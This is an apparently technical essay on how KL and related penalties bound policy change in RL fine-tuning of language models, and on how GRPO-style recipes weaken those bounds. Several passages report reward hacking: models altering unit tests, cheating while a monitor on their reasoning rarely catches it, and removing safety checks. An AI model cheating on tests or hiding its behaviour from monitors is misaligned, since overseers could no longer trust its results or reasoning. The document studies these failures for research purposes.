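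They also tested modified versions of PPO over 25 random seeds. In a cart-balancing task, versions with α below 1 beat standard PPO by a wider margin as the reward became noisier. In the hardest versions of a grid task with one hidden reward, α = 0.7 did best. These experiments measured reward, so they give no direct evidence of how far retraining moves a policy.

### Penalising the states an agent visits

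For an agent that acts repeatedly, the developer can penalise changes in its visits, meaning the share of discounted time it spends taking each action in each state. REPS does this with KL. The mean reward per step is linear in these shares, and the set of shares that some policy can produce is convex, so the one-step proof applies. The TV between the old and new visits is therefore at most δ/(2β), whatever the horizon. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.005. With the same values and γ = 0.99, a KL penalty on action probabilities gives a limit of 49.5, which is vacuous because TV cannot exceed 1.

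The improvement comes from an extra term in the penalty, the KL divergence between state distributions. Müller and Cayci use the identity that the KL divergence between two distributions of state-action visits equals this term plus the average KL divergence between action probabilities. The extra term penalises drifting, through small changes in action, into states that the reference rarely visits, but it can also stop the agent from reaching better states among them.

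*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a penalty on actions gives some control over visits. If every policy visits every state at some minimum rate, Shannon entropy (the usual kind) and Tsallis entropy with α = 1/2 are both strongly convex over visits, with a slightly smaller constant for Tsallis. Both constants are for distance in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squared differences), which makes them less useful than they look.

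A quadratic penalty is β/2 times the squared Euclidean distance from the reference's visits. Its constant in Euclidean distance is β, but with n state-action pairs it only limits TV to nδ/(2β). For 1,000 pairs, this is 1,000 times as loose as the KL limit. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a Euclidean constant of αβ for their version of the Tsallis penalty on visits, with α above 1 and up to 2. At α = 2 that penalty is the full chi-squared divergence, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives a much stronger result, the same constant of 2β in the summed distance. The quadratic penalty also penalises a given change equally in every state, familiar or not. Its one advantage is that it stays finite when the agent enters a state the reference never visits.

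### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for a chi-squared penalty on visits when the training reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Unlike a bound based on δ, this assumption allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely visits.

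To see how their theorem works, subtract each reward's mean under the reference and divide by its standard deviation. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving to a new policy can raise the mean of that error by at most √χ², where χ² is the divergence between the new visits and the reference's. Therefore

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

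Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. By the same argument, the gain in any reward with finite variance is at most √χ² standard deviations. Limiting χ² therefore limits how much a policy can gain from heavy-tailed reward errors, which limiting KL does not.

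The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework. Setting λ this way requires an estimate of ρ. Taking the square root also removes the strong convexity that bounds how far the policy moves. In the coding task, √χ² grows in proportion to the change in pass rate, so the optimal pass rate stays at 10% if λ is above 0.3 and rises to 100% if λ is below 0.3. Near that threshold, a small change in reward would switch the policy between these two rates. A developer who wants the stability bound should penalise χ² itself.

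There is no simple formula for how often a policy visits each state and action, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate the divergence, subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the reward, and alternate these steps with PPO updates. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

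| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

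The glucose simulation shows why action penalties can fail. The proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the states visited recovered 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

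The evidence for penalising visits is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared. A KL penalty on visits scored −48.9 for glucose, nearly as good as chi-squared, and a KL penalty on states alone had the best pandemic score, −10.24. Penalising states alone with chi-squared did worse on traffic than either action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strengths using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. However, they report that penalties on visits and chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

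In the language-model test, penalising actions is the same as penalising visits, because each prompt gets a single response. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL in that test and varied less between seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and visit penalties to diverge as developers train models on long conversations and tool use. Whether they do depends partly on how developers add up the penalty. An undiscounted KL on every token already applies to the whole transcript, and the one-step limit then still holds.

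## Checking whether a training run meets the assumptions

The bounds apply to a run that maximises J with a known β and a fixed reference, and that ends close to the maximum. Language-model training often violates these assumptions, in ways that tend to make the real penalty weaker than the stated one. Most violations are visible in the configuration or the logs.

Much of this training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and converts each reward into an advantage:

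A_i = ( r_i − group mean ) / ( group standard deviation )

GRPO then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually puts the KL penalty directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, while standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward. This choice affects several of the checks below.

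### The run has a penalty

The simplest way for a training run to breach the assumptions is to set the regularisation coefficient to zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describe DeepSeek's recipes, and *Magistral* (2025) describes one of Mistral's. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers an open model, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) covers a model for advanced science and mathematics problems. *ARMOR* (2026) describes DAPO, a widely copied variant of GRPO.

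| Recipe | KL coefficient | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | The latest policy replaces the reference every 400 steps |
| *Magistral* | None | Mistral found the cost of keeping a reference model unjustified |
| *Olmo 3* | None | KL from the starting model grows during training |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain | A weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | The policy and a reference together exceeded the memory of two GPUs |
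| DAPO, according to *ARMOR* | None | Separate limits on upward and downward updates |

Research runs have similar values. The coefficient is 0.001 in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 0.0001 in *Through the Valley* (2025) and zero in *DeepTool* (2026).

With β = 0.001, a reward change of δ = 0.01 gives a one-step limit of 0.01/0.002 = 5 and a tanh limit of 0.9999. The bound guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 only if the reward changes by no more than 0.0002, which is 1/5000 of the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. So even if the run meets every other assumption, the general bound rules out almost no change in the policy at this coefficient.

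Without a penalty, the final policy depends on when training stops. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one earns d more reward. Exact gradient ascent on the log-odds takes 13.3/d units of time to give the better response a probability of 90%, and 108/d to give it 99%. A lead of 0.01 therefore produces the same probabilities as a lead of 0.1, but takes ten times as much training. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* works through a similar case, in which "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5. After four episodes the probability of "wedding" is 0.88, and its log-odds keep growing. The post attributes this to a value estimate that oscillates between the two rewards, while commenters attributed it to the constant learning rate and poor exploration. Under either explanation, a modest difference in reward makes the policy nearly certain to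 choose the better response.

### The run ends near the optimum

Because J need not be concave in a network's weights, training can stall far from the optimum, as a case with two responses shows. Let θ be the log-odds of the better response, θ_ref its log-odds under the reference, p its probability and d its lead in reward. Then

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) · ( d − β(θ − θ_ref) )

The second factor is zero only at the optimum, so J has no other local maximum here, but the factor p(1 − p) makes the slope tiny whenever p is near 0 or 1. In a coding task where the reference passes the tests once in a million attempts, a pass earns 1, and β is 0.05, the slope at the reference is only 0.000001, which looks like convergence. But the gap is 0.309, and the TV from the optimum is 0.998.

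Proofs of convergence deal with this through an inequality of the form

gap ≤ C · ‖gradient‖²

which rules out false peaks but is only as useful as C is small. Mei and colleagues prove it for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every action in every state. Their C grows as one over the square of the policy's smallest action probability, so at one in a million it carries a factor of 10¹². They also prove that this probability stays above some positive level during training. With exact gradients the gap therefore shrinks exponentially in time, which optimisation theorists call linear convergence. Without a penalty it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

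*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, May 2026) extends the result to log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an action relative to the reference is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the features can represent the q-values of every softmax policy, up to a constant in each state. The convergence rate depends on the starting weights, so the theorem gives no general estimate of how long training takes.

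The proof requires the KL penalty to grow without limit as the weights grow, which keeps the weights bounded. To ensure this, the theorem requires that the actions with the highest weighted sum of features always have zero total probability under the reference. Continuous actions can satisfy this condition, but a finite set of actions cannot if the reference gives each one some probability, because at least one action always attains the maximum. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so the theorem would not cover it even if its network were linear in fixed features.

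Estimating the gradient from samples makes stalling worse. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing a solution. In the other groups every reward is the same. *ExTra* (2026) explains that all the advantages are then zero and only the KL term still has a gradient. That term pulls the policy back towards the reference. *Olmo 3* and *Magistral* drop groups with identical rewards from training. This makes each batch more informative, but the gradient norm in the logs then covers only the prompts the model sometimes solves.

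Entropy can mislead in the same way. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that, for softmax policies trained without a penalty, the gradient norm is at most twice the policy's entropy. A policy that has collapsed onto one answer therefore has a small gradient whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper's upper bound on lost reward is the gradient norm divided by a quantity proportional to the probability of the best response, so it is loose when that response is rare.

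Other runs collapse outright. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested a KL penalty on a number-puzzle task, training only on samples from the current policy, and the reward crashed to zero around step 900. The paper's explanation is that the penalty limits the average departure from the reference but does not suppress single updates to which the policy is very sensitive. The test used only one coefficient, and a strong enough KL loss did prevent collapse in another of the paper's setups. In *ARMOR*, coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed a fall in validation performance, while 1.0 kept the run stable but stopped it from learning much. A weaker penalty was enough in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), where GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without a KL term and a coefficient of 0.04 stabilised it, though that penalty measured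 departure from the policy that had generated the latest samples.

Comparing values of J can reveal these failures but cannot rule them out. If a trained policy has a lower J than the reference policy, whose J is its mean reward, the gap is at least the difference between the two values. If a second run with another seed reaches a higher J, that also proves a gap in the first run. When a run passes both tests, the consistency check described earlier can still reveal a stall, provided the check includes responses that the policy has stopped giving.

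### The reference stays fixed

DeepSeek's recipe replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. To see what this does, suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the reset. The first round gives π₁ proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The second starts from π₁ and multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β )

If each of k training rounds reaches its optimum and uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the final policy is the optimum for the original reference with strength β/k. In the business plan example at β = 0.1, the probability of flattery is 0.405 after one round, 0.649 after two and 0.974 after five. If the developers swap the two rewards and repeat all five rounds from the original reference, the final probability is 0.002. The total variation distance between the two five-round policies is 0.972, compared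 with 0.320 for a single round.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. At 400 steps per round, that is 26 rounds, which gives an effective β of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. The rounds probably stop well short of their optima, so the policy will have moved less than this figure implies. But a developer still can't claim the protection of β = 0.001 measured from the starting model. One sign that a run breaks the assumption of a fixed reference model is a KL curve that drops to zero at every reset while the KL from the original model keeps climbing.

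Some developers rely on clipping instead. PPO and GRPO divide the new probability of a sampled action by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε for an action with a positive advantage, the gradient from that sample is zero. *KLip-PPO* (2026) interprets clipping as a sample-by-sample penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies. The policy that produces the samples is itself updated during training, so clipping does not limit the total change in the policy. With ε = 0.2, 76 updates that each raise a small probability by the full 20% multiply it by about a million.

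DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. This puts the upper limit on the probability ratio, 1 + ε, at 11, and a ratio of 11 per update compounds to more than a million in six updates. The lower limit, 1 − ε, never applies because it is negative and the ratio cannot be. If every update uses fresh samples from the current policy, the ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is taken, so the clip has no effect, as *Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes for image models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that the ratio also approaches 1 as the step size shrinks, so fixed thresholds stop mattering. A low fraction of clipped samples therefore gives no information about how far the policy has drifted since training began.

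### The reward keeps its scale

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of reward differences. When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, this division also changes the effective β.

Suppose all eight responses in a group for an easy prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1. The developers then add a bonus of 0.001 for a preferred heading, and one of the eight responses uses that heading. The group's mean reward is now 1.000125, and the standard deviation is 0.00033.

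| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the odd one out | Advantage of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| All eight earn 1 | None | 0 |
| One earns 1.001, seven earn 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One earns 1, seven earn 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

Training reinforces the heading as strongly as it would a correct answer among seven wrong ones. A bonus of a millionth would have the same effect, while a bonus of exactly zero would have none. A small change in reward therefore causes a jump in reinforcement, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

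The jump carries over to the final policy. Averaged over random groups of eight, the push is as strong as an undivided reward difference of 1.86 to 2.65 would give, depending on how common the heading is but not on the size of the bonus. Suppose the reference uses the heading half the time, δ is 0.001 and β is 1, a very strong penalty by current standards. Without the division, the bonus would raise the heading's share from 50% to 50.03%. With it, the share settles at about 91%. The one-step bound allows a shift of 0.05 percentage points, and the actual shift is more than 800 times that.

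*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives a related result for pass-or-fail rewards when β is large. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the KL from the starting policy to the optimum about 1/(2β²) at any pass rate p, instead of about p(1 − p)/(2β²). This multiplies the KL by about 100 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time.

*Olmo 3* doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because doing so makes the size of an update depend on a question's difficulty. *Magistral* subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, which covers many prompts. If the minibatch standard deviation is 0.5, the heading's advantage is only 0.00175. Subtracting the KL penalty from each reward before dividing would also help, since the division would then scale the reward and the penalty by the same factor.

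Dropping the division can also make results worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, the figure was 0%, below the 5% before training, while average accuracy was 29%, compared with 30% for standard GRPO. Magnifying a small reward can be useful if the developer cares about it. To find out how the division affects the penalty, a developer can log each group's standard deviation and multiply β by it. In the heading example, a β of 1 becomes 0.00033 in the units of the original reward.

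### The gradient belongs to the KL divergence

Training code estimates the KL penalty from samples. Write x for π_ref(y)/π(y), where y comes from the current policy. Three estimators are common:

k1 = −log x

k2 = (log x)² / 2

k3 = x − 1 − log x

Both k1 and k3 average to KL(π ‖ π_ref). Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative, and the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* puts it in the loss. But training uses the estimator's gradient. Differentiating k3 with the sample treated as fixed gives (1 − x) times the gradient of log π(y), which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the other direction. Differentiating k1 the same way gives a gradient that averages to zero, so there is no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. *REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends k2 in the loss for this reason, and warns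 that the k3 gradient has extremely high variance when the policy has nearly stopped giving a response that the reference still gives.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most for rare responses. Suppose a response with probability one in a million under the reference earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives that response 2.2% of the time under the intended penalty, but 90% of the time under the penalty that results from putting k3 in the loss. Let x be the response's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. As the response becomes more common than it was under the reference, the intended penalty opposes further increases with strength β · log(1/x), which keeps growing, while the strength of the k3 version is β · (1 − x), which never exceeds β.

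The reversed penalty also lacks a usable stability bound. Suppose two responses each earn a reward of 1 and have a reference probability of one in a million. At the optimum under the reversed penalty, each has a probability of 45%. If the reward for one then rises by 0.000001, its probability rises to 81% and the other's falls to 9%. Under the intended KL penalty, the same change in reward would change the odds between them by 0.001%.

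*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that k3 in the loss barely regularises even at a reasonable β. It credits the result on biased gradients to Tang and Munos and recommends k1 in the reward, which has the same average gradient as k2 in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 but multiplies it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's. This gives the correct average gradient if the code also differentiates the ratio. The main results in *ARMOR* use k3, so they may understate the effect of a correctly differentiated penalty at the same coefficient, although the paper also tests k2.

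Clipping the log-ratio, as Tang and colleagues do in their estimates, also caps the penalty. If training subtracts β times a log-ratio clipped at 5, the penalty for any response is at most 5β, or 0.5 at β = 0.1. Without clipping, a policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy would have a penalty of 1.38 at the same β. The configuration file should therefore record the estimator, whether it is applied in the loss or the reward, and any clipping, since two runs with the same β can have very different penalties.

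### The entropy coefficient stays constant

An entropy bonus has the same theory as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but for a language model a uniform reference would mostly generate nonsense text. Shen proves an upper bound on the lost reward that includes a term that grows with the coefficient, the response length and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of 1,000 tokens and a single best response, this term is 11,513 times the coefficient. *Beyond Correctness* uses an entropy coefficient of 0.001, which makes the term 11.5, so the bound is vacuous if the final score is at most 1.

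The experimental results are also discouraging. Shen found that an entropy bonus gave GRPO minimal gains on mathematics, and cites a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues in which accuracy stayed the same as the bonus varied. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when fewer were. A fixed coefficient does not even keep entropy steady. In one of Shen's runs, entropy was stable early on but fluctuated sharply after step 200. Mistral reports in *Magistral* that, with the same coefficient, entropy fell on mathematics data and exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code.

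Developers have therefore turned to other controls. Shen restricts the bonus to the most probable tokens and adjusts its coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range, which beat the baselines in mathematics tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a bonus in the Skywork-OR1 recipe that applies only when entropy drops below a target. Developers can also raise GRPO's upper clipping limit. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), entropy fell steadily with a limit of 0.2, but with a higher limit it rose and test accuracy improved greatly. Mistral also raised the limit, adjusting it between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable.

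These controls may produce better models, but they don't give a value for the β in the bounds. The limit δ/(2β) holds only if the old and new runs have identical penalties. An adaptive coefficient can settle at different values under the two rewards, and a bonus that has switched off adds no curvature. Stable entropy also isn't evidence of a stable policy. In the business plan example, a policy that flatters 80% of the time has the same entropy as one that is frank 80% of the time.

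### Plans and wording

Even a penalty that works as intended may not restrain the behaviour a developer cares about. One view is that penalising KL divergence from a reference model keeps the trained model's sentences natural but barely constrains its plans and goals.

A simple calculation partly supports this view. Suppose a coding model can cheat by writing a program that recognises the test cases. The reference policy does so once in a thousand responses, cheating gets a reward of 1, and honest attempts at a hard problem get 0. A policy that always cheats, but otherwise writes exactly as the reference does when it cheats, has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the reward for cheating, and the optimal policy cheats 96% of the time. The penalty for choosing to cheat applies once, however long the program, but the penalty for an unusual style accumulates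 with every token, so a change of style that adds a KL of 0.05 per token has a penalty of 2.5 over 500 tokens.

The penalty also covers plans, because it applies to whole responses. KL is exactly the sum of two parts, the KL between the overall shares of each kind of behaviour and the average KL within each kind. *Rate or Fate?* derives this split for good and bad answers. The first part is never larger than the total, and the limit on odds applies to it directly. At β = 0.5, cheating in the example could rise from 0.1% to at most 0.7%. There is some evidence that the penalty affects more than phrasing in practice. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) trained a language model to judge responses, and found that when the KL coefficient was too small, the model tended to collapse onto a few benchmark subsets and show biases towards some domains. Those are changes in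 judgement, but they don't show that the penalty restrains long-term plans.

The penalty on a behaviour grows as its probability under the reference falls, whether it is a plan or a choice of wording. It restrains a plan well if the reference almost never adopts that plan and β is large. At β = 0.001, the penalty for always adopting a one-in-a-million plan is only 0.014, and the penalty for always producing a particular 100-token string with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is 0.092. Both are too small to offset a reward of 1. DeepSeek's experience is consistent with this. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that longer training on a learned preference reward may lead to reward hacking, and the developers used that reward only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

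A developer worried about one kind of behaviour could penalise only the first part of the KL. *Rate or Fate?* analyses such a penalty and shows that it acts on the total share of bad answers without affecting the mix within the good or bad group. The developer would need a classifier that reliably recognises bad answers, and training on the reward may teach the policy to produce bad answers that the classifier misses.

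## Testing by retraining on a changed reward

The general bounds rule out very little at commonly used penalty strengths, so a developer has to change the reward and retrain to learn how far a particular change moves the policy. The comparison is easy to misread because two runs on the same reward also produce different policies, and a steep but continuous response to a small change can look like a jump.

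### Setting up the test

The developer changes one term in the reward by a known amount and keeps everything else the same, including the starting weights, the reference policy, β, the prompts and the number of training steps. If the reward comes from a written rule, the edit itself gives the amount. If it comes from a retrained reward model, the developer can mix the old and new scores:

r_λ(y) = r₁(y) + λ · ( r₂(y) − r₁(y) )

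Setting λ to 0.1 gives every response a tenth of its full change, so the span and δ are also a tenth of their full size, even if that size is unknown.

The changed and unchanged rewards each need several training runs with different random seeds, and the same number of runs. A seed fixes a run's chance events, such as the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples. The model already in use is a poor substitute for the runs on the unchanged reward, since its developers may have trained it with different code or data. Another useful control adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, with a different constant for each prompt. This shouldn't change the optimal policy, so if the trained policy changes by more than it varies between seeds, the training code probably has a fault.

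KL divergence between an old and a new policy is simple to estimate because the developer can compute the log-probability of any response under both models. The developer averages log( π₂(y)/π₁(y) ) over responses from the new policy, and log( π₁(y)/π₂(y) ) over responses from the old one. Two control runs share the same optimum, so any KL divergence between them comes from imperfect training.

TV over whole responses is a poor measure for long text. If two policies differ by a KL of 0.01 per token, the total KL over 500 tokens is 5. The TV is then about 0.89 if the log-ratios are roughly normal, though a reader might not notice any difference. A more informative comparison is how often each policy shows behaviours chosen in advance, such as flattery, refusals or cheating on tests. For each behaviour, the difference between the two rates is the TV.

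The test should also include task scores, but they can't replace measuring the behaviours. In the earlier coding example at β = 0.1, a bonus for comments changed the style of most programs but not the pass rate. Some test prompts should be ones for which the reward did not change. The optimum for those prompts is unchanged, but one network responds to all prompts, so training it on some can change its responses to others.

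### Variation between seeds

Suppose a developer makes a small change to the reward in the business plan example and trains five models on each version.

| Reward | Flattery rate in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36%, 38%, 41%, 43%, 47% | 41% |
| Changed | 41%, 45%, 48%, 50%, 56% | 48% |

With only one model per reward, the developer could have found anything from a 6-point fall in flattery to a 20-point rise. With all ten runs, five per reward, the estimated rise is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 14.3. Because the interval includes zero, the runs don't quite establish that flattery increased.

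Averaging the TV between pairs of runs would overstate the effect. An unchanged run and a changed run differ by 0.078 on average, but two unchanged runs already differ by 0.054. Since TV is never negative, seed variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. To remove this variation, the developer has to subtract squared differences. The mean squared difference is 89 squared percentage points between an unchanged and a changed run, and 37 and 63 within the two groups, which average 50. Subtracting 50 from 89 leaves 39, whose square root gives a shift of 6.2 percentage points. KL grows roughly with the square of small differences, so for KL the developer can subtract the within-group average directly.

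If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, detecting a true shift of 5 points four times out of five takes about 17 runs per reward. Few developers would pay for that many runs of a large model. They could use a smaller one, but the test would then miss any behaviour that the smaller model never discovers.

The developer should also report every run separately. If half the runs produce policies that flatter 5% of the time and the other half produce policies that flatter 95% of the time, the mean is 50%, but no policy is near it. That mean could rise gradually as the reward changes even if each run that changes jumps straight from 5% to 95%.

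### A steep response or a jump

Comparing only two rewards can't show whether the optimal policy jumps, as it does at a tie without a penalty, or changes steeply but continuously, as it does with a penalty and a small β. The table gives the probability of one of two initially equally likely responses after that response receives a bonus. The middle columns use exact gradient ascent on the log-odds, with training time in the same units as in the previous section.

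| Bonus | β = 0.001, at the optimum | No penalty, 1,000 units | No penalty, 10,000 units | No penalty, at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.866 | 0.989 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.731 | 0.562 | 0.866 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.562 | 1 |

A developer who tried only the bonus of 0.01 would see a large change in every column. As the bonus gets smaller, the effect shrinks in every column except the last, and no finite run of this kind reaches that column.

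In a plot of log-odds against the bonus, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β at the penalised optimum. Longer training also helps distinguish penalised from unpenalised runs, because the plot gets steeper for an unpenalised run, as the two middle columns show, but not for a penalised run that has reached its optimum.

When the responses aren't tied at first, the switch occurs where the bonus cancels the other response's lead, and the developer has to search for that point. Suppose the behaviour changes somewhere between a bonus of 0 and a bonus of 0.1. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change narrows the interval to 0.0008 after seven rounds. At β = 0.001, the tanh bound allows a shift of at most 0.19 across that interval. A larger shift would mean that the run breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, perhaps because GRPO's division by the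 group's standard deviation is magnifying tiny differences. Even then, the experiment can only show that the transition is narrower than the spacing between the bonuses, not that the behaviour changes discontinuously.

### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu carried out a small version of this test. Xu trained models from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each class. Two of these models, Model-1 and Model-2, used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in the safety reward model, which Xu modified slightly for Model-2. Xu reports significant and widespread shifts in performance on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

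For a third model, Xu kept Model-1's rewards and removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Performance again differed considerably from Model-1's. Xu takes the two comparisons as strong evidence that the map from rewards to policies is brittle.

These results are weaker evidence than that because Xu doesn't give the size of the change to the safety reward, so nobody can calculate δ/β, and reports no repeat runs. Xu says elsewhere in the paper that noise from sampling and gradient updates causes the run-to-run variance commonly seen in practice. With one run per condition, that variance could account for some or all of the differences.

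The training settings also make large shifts unsurprising. Xu used a KL coefficient of 0.001 with the k3 estimator in the loss, normalised the rewards within groups of eight responses, and trained for one pass through the data. As the previous section explained, k3 in the loss penalises departures only weakly, and normalising within groups can magnify small differences. Even with a correctly implemented penalty at 0.001 and a continuous map from rewards to policies, a reward change with a span of 0.005 could move a behaviour from 7.6% of responses to 92.4%.

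Removing 200 prompts doesn't change the reward for any response to the remaining prompts, so the optimum on those prompts stays the same. It does change which prompts share a batch, much as a new seed would. If repeated runs confirmed the effect, they would show that the policy is sensitive to its training data, which matters to developers but isn't covered by the theorem about rewards.

The same problem affects the data-mixture experiments by Liang and colleagues (2025) that Xu reviews. They trained multimodal models on several domains with automatically checkable rewards. Leaving out one dataset, such as the science questions in ScienceQA, changed scores by large amounts that varied across test sets, and different strategies for choosing the mixture gave different patterns of performance. Xu argues that the mixture shapes the "effective reward", the combined reward that the policy optimises.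 But Xu calls this evidence only suggestive, because changing a mixture is a significant intervention and nobody knows how large a reward change it corresponds to.

Treating a mixture as a reward raises a further difficulty. A policy that could reach its optimum on each prompt separately would respond identically to a prompt whether that prompt made up 1% of the training data or 10%. The sensitivity that Liang and colleagues found must therefore come from limited training or from prompts sharing one network. Xu acknowledges that the framework lacks systematic experiments to test its predictions quantitatively. Repeating Model-1 with five seeds, and training five more models at each of λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, would provide much of this missing evidence. Using a much smaller model would make these 20 runs practical.

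### Weak and strong graders

Xu's other cases involve larger changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compares two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks with different graders. One grader did not detect when the model altered the unit tests meant to check its code, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The copy with the stricter grader attempted to cheat close to 0% of the time at the same training step.

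The reward change behind this difference was probably very large. If a passing program earned 1 and a failing one 0, the stricter grader cut the reward for a successful cheat by 1, which is the entire range. At β = 0.1, the odds of cheating at the penalised optimum would fall by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and the rate would drop from 80% to 0.02%. Any β up to about 0.17 would bring the rate below 1%. The result is therefore as consistent with a smooth response as with a jump.

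Xu attaches more weight to a follow-up by Baker and colleagues, who also penalised the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more problems honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu describes this as an abrupt shift to hidden deception, but acknowledges that the size of the penalty is unknown. A continuous response could produce the same outcome. Suppose one cheat in a thousand originally came with innocent-looking reasoning, and the monitor took 1 off the reward for all the others. At β = 0.1, 96% of cheats would then come with innocent-looking reasoning.

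The o3-mini comparison also shows why it matters which behaviours are tested. Both copies scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main evaluation, which checks answers to 44 prompts for malicious or illegal suggestions, so a tester who relied on it would have reported no change. But the copy that had learned to cheat was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and more likely to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its objective.

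### A length penalty of 0.0003 per token

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for a requested number of tokens. A correct answer earned 1, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for each token above or below the requested length. Xu presents this penalty as a tie-breaker, a small extra term that selects among equally good policies.

The coefficient is small, but it multiplies the number of tokens by which a response misses its target. Training targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so the penalty for missing by 3,900 was 1.17, more than the reward for a correct answer. A model that ignored the target and always wrote 2,000 tokens would have lost 0.29 per response on average. The penalty was therefore a substantial second objective, and any theory of reward would predict the resulting change in behaviour.

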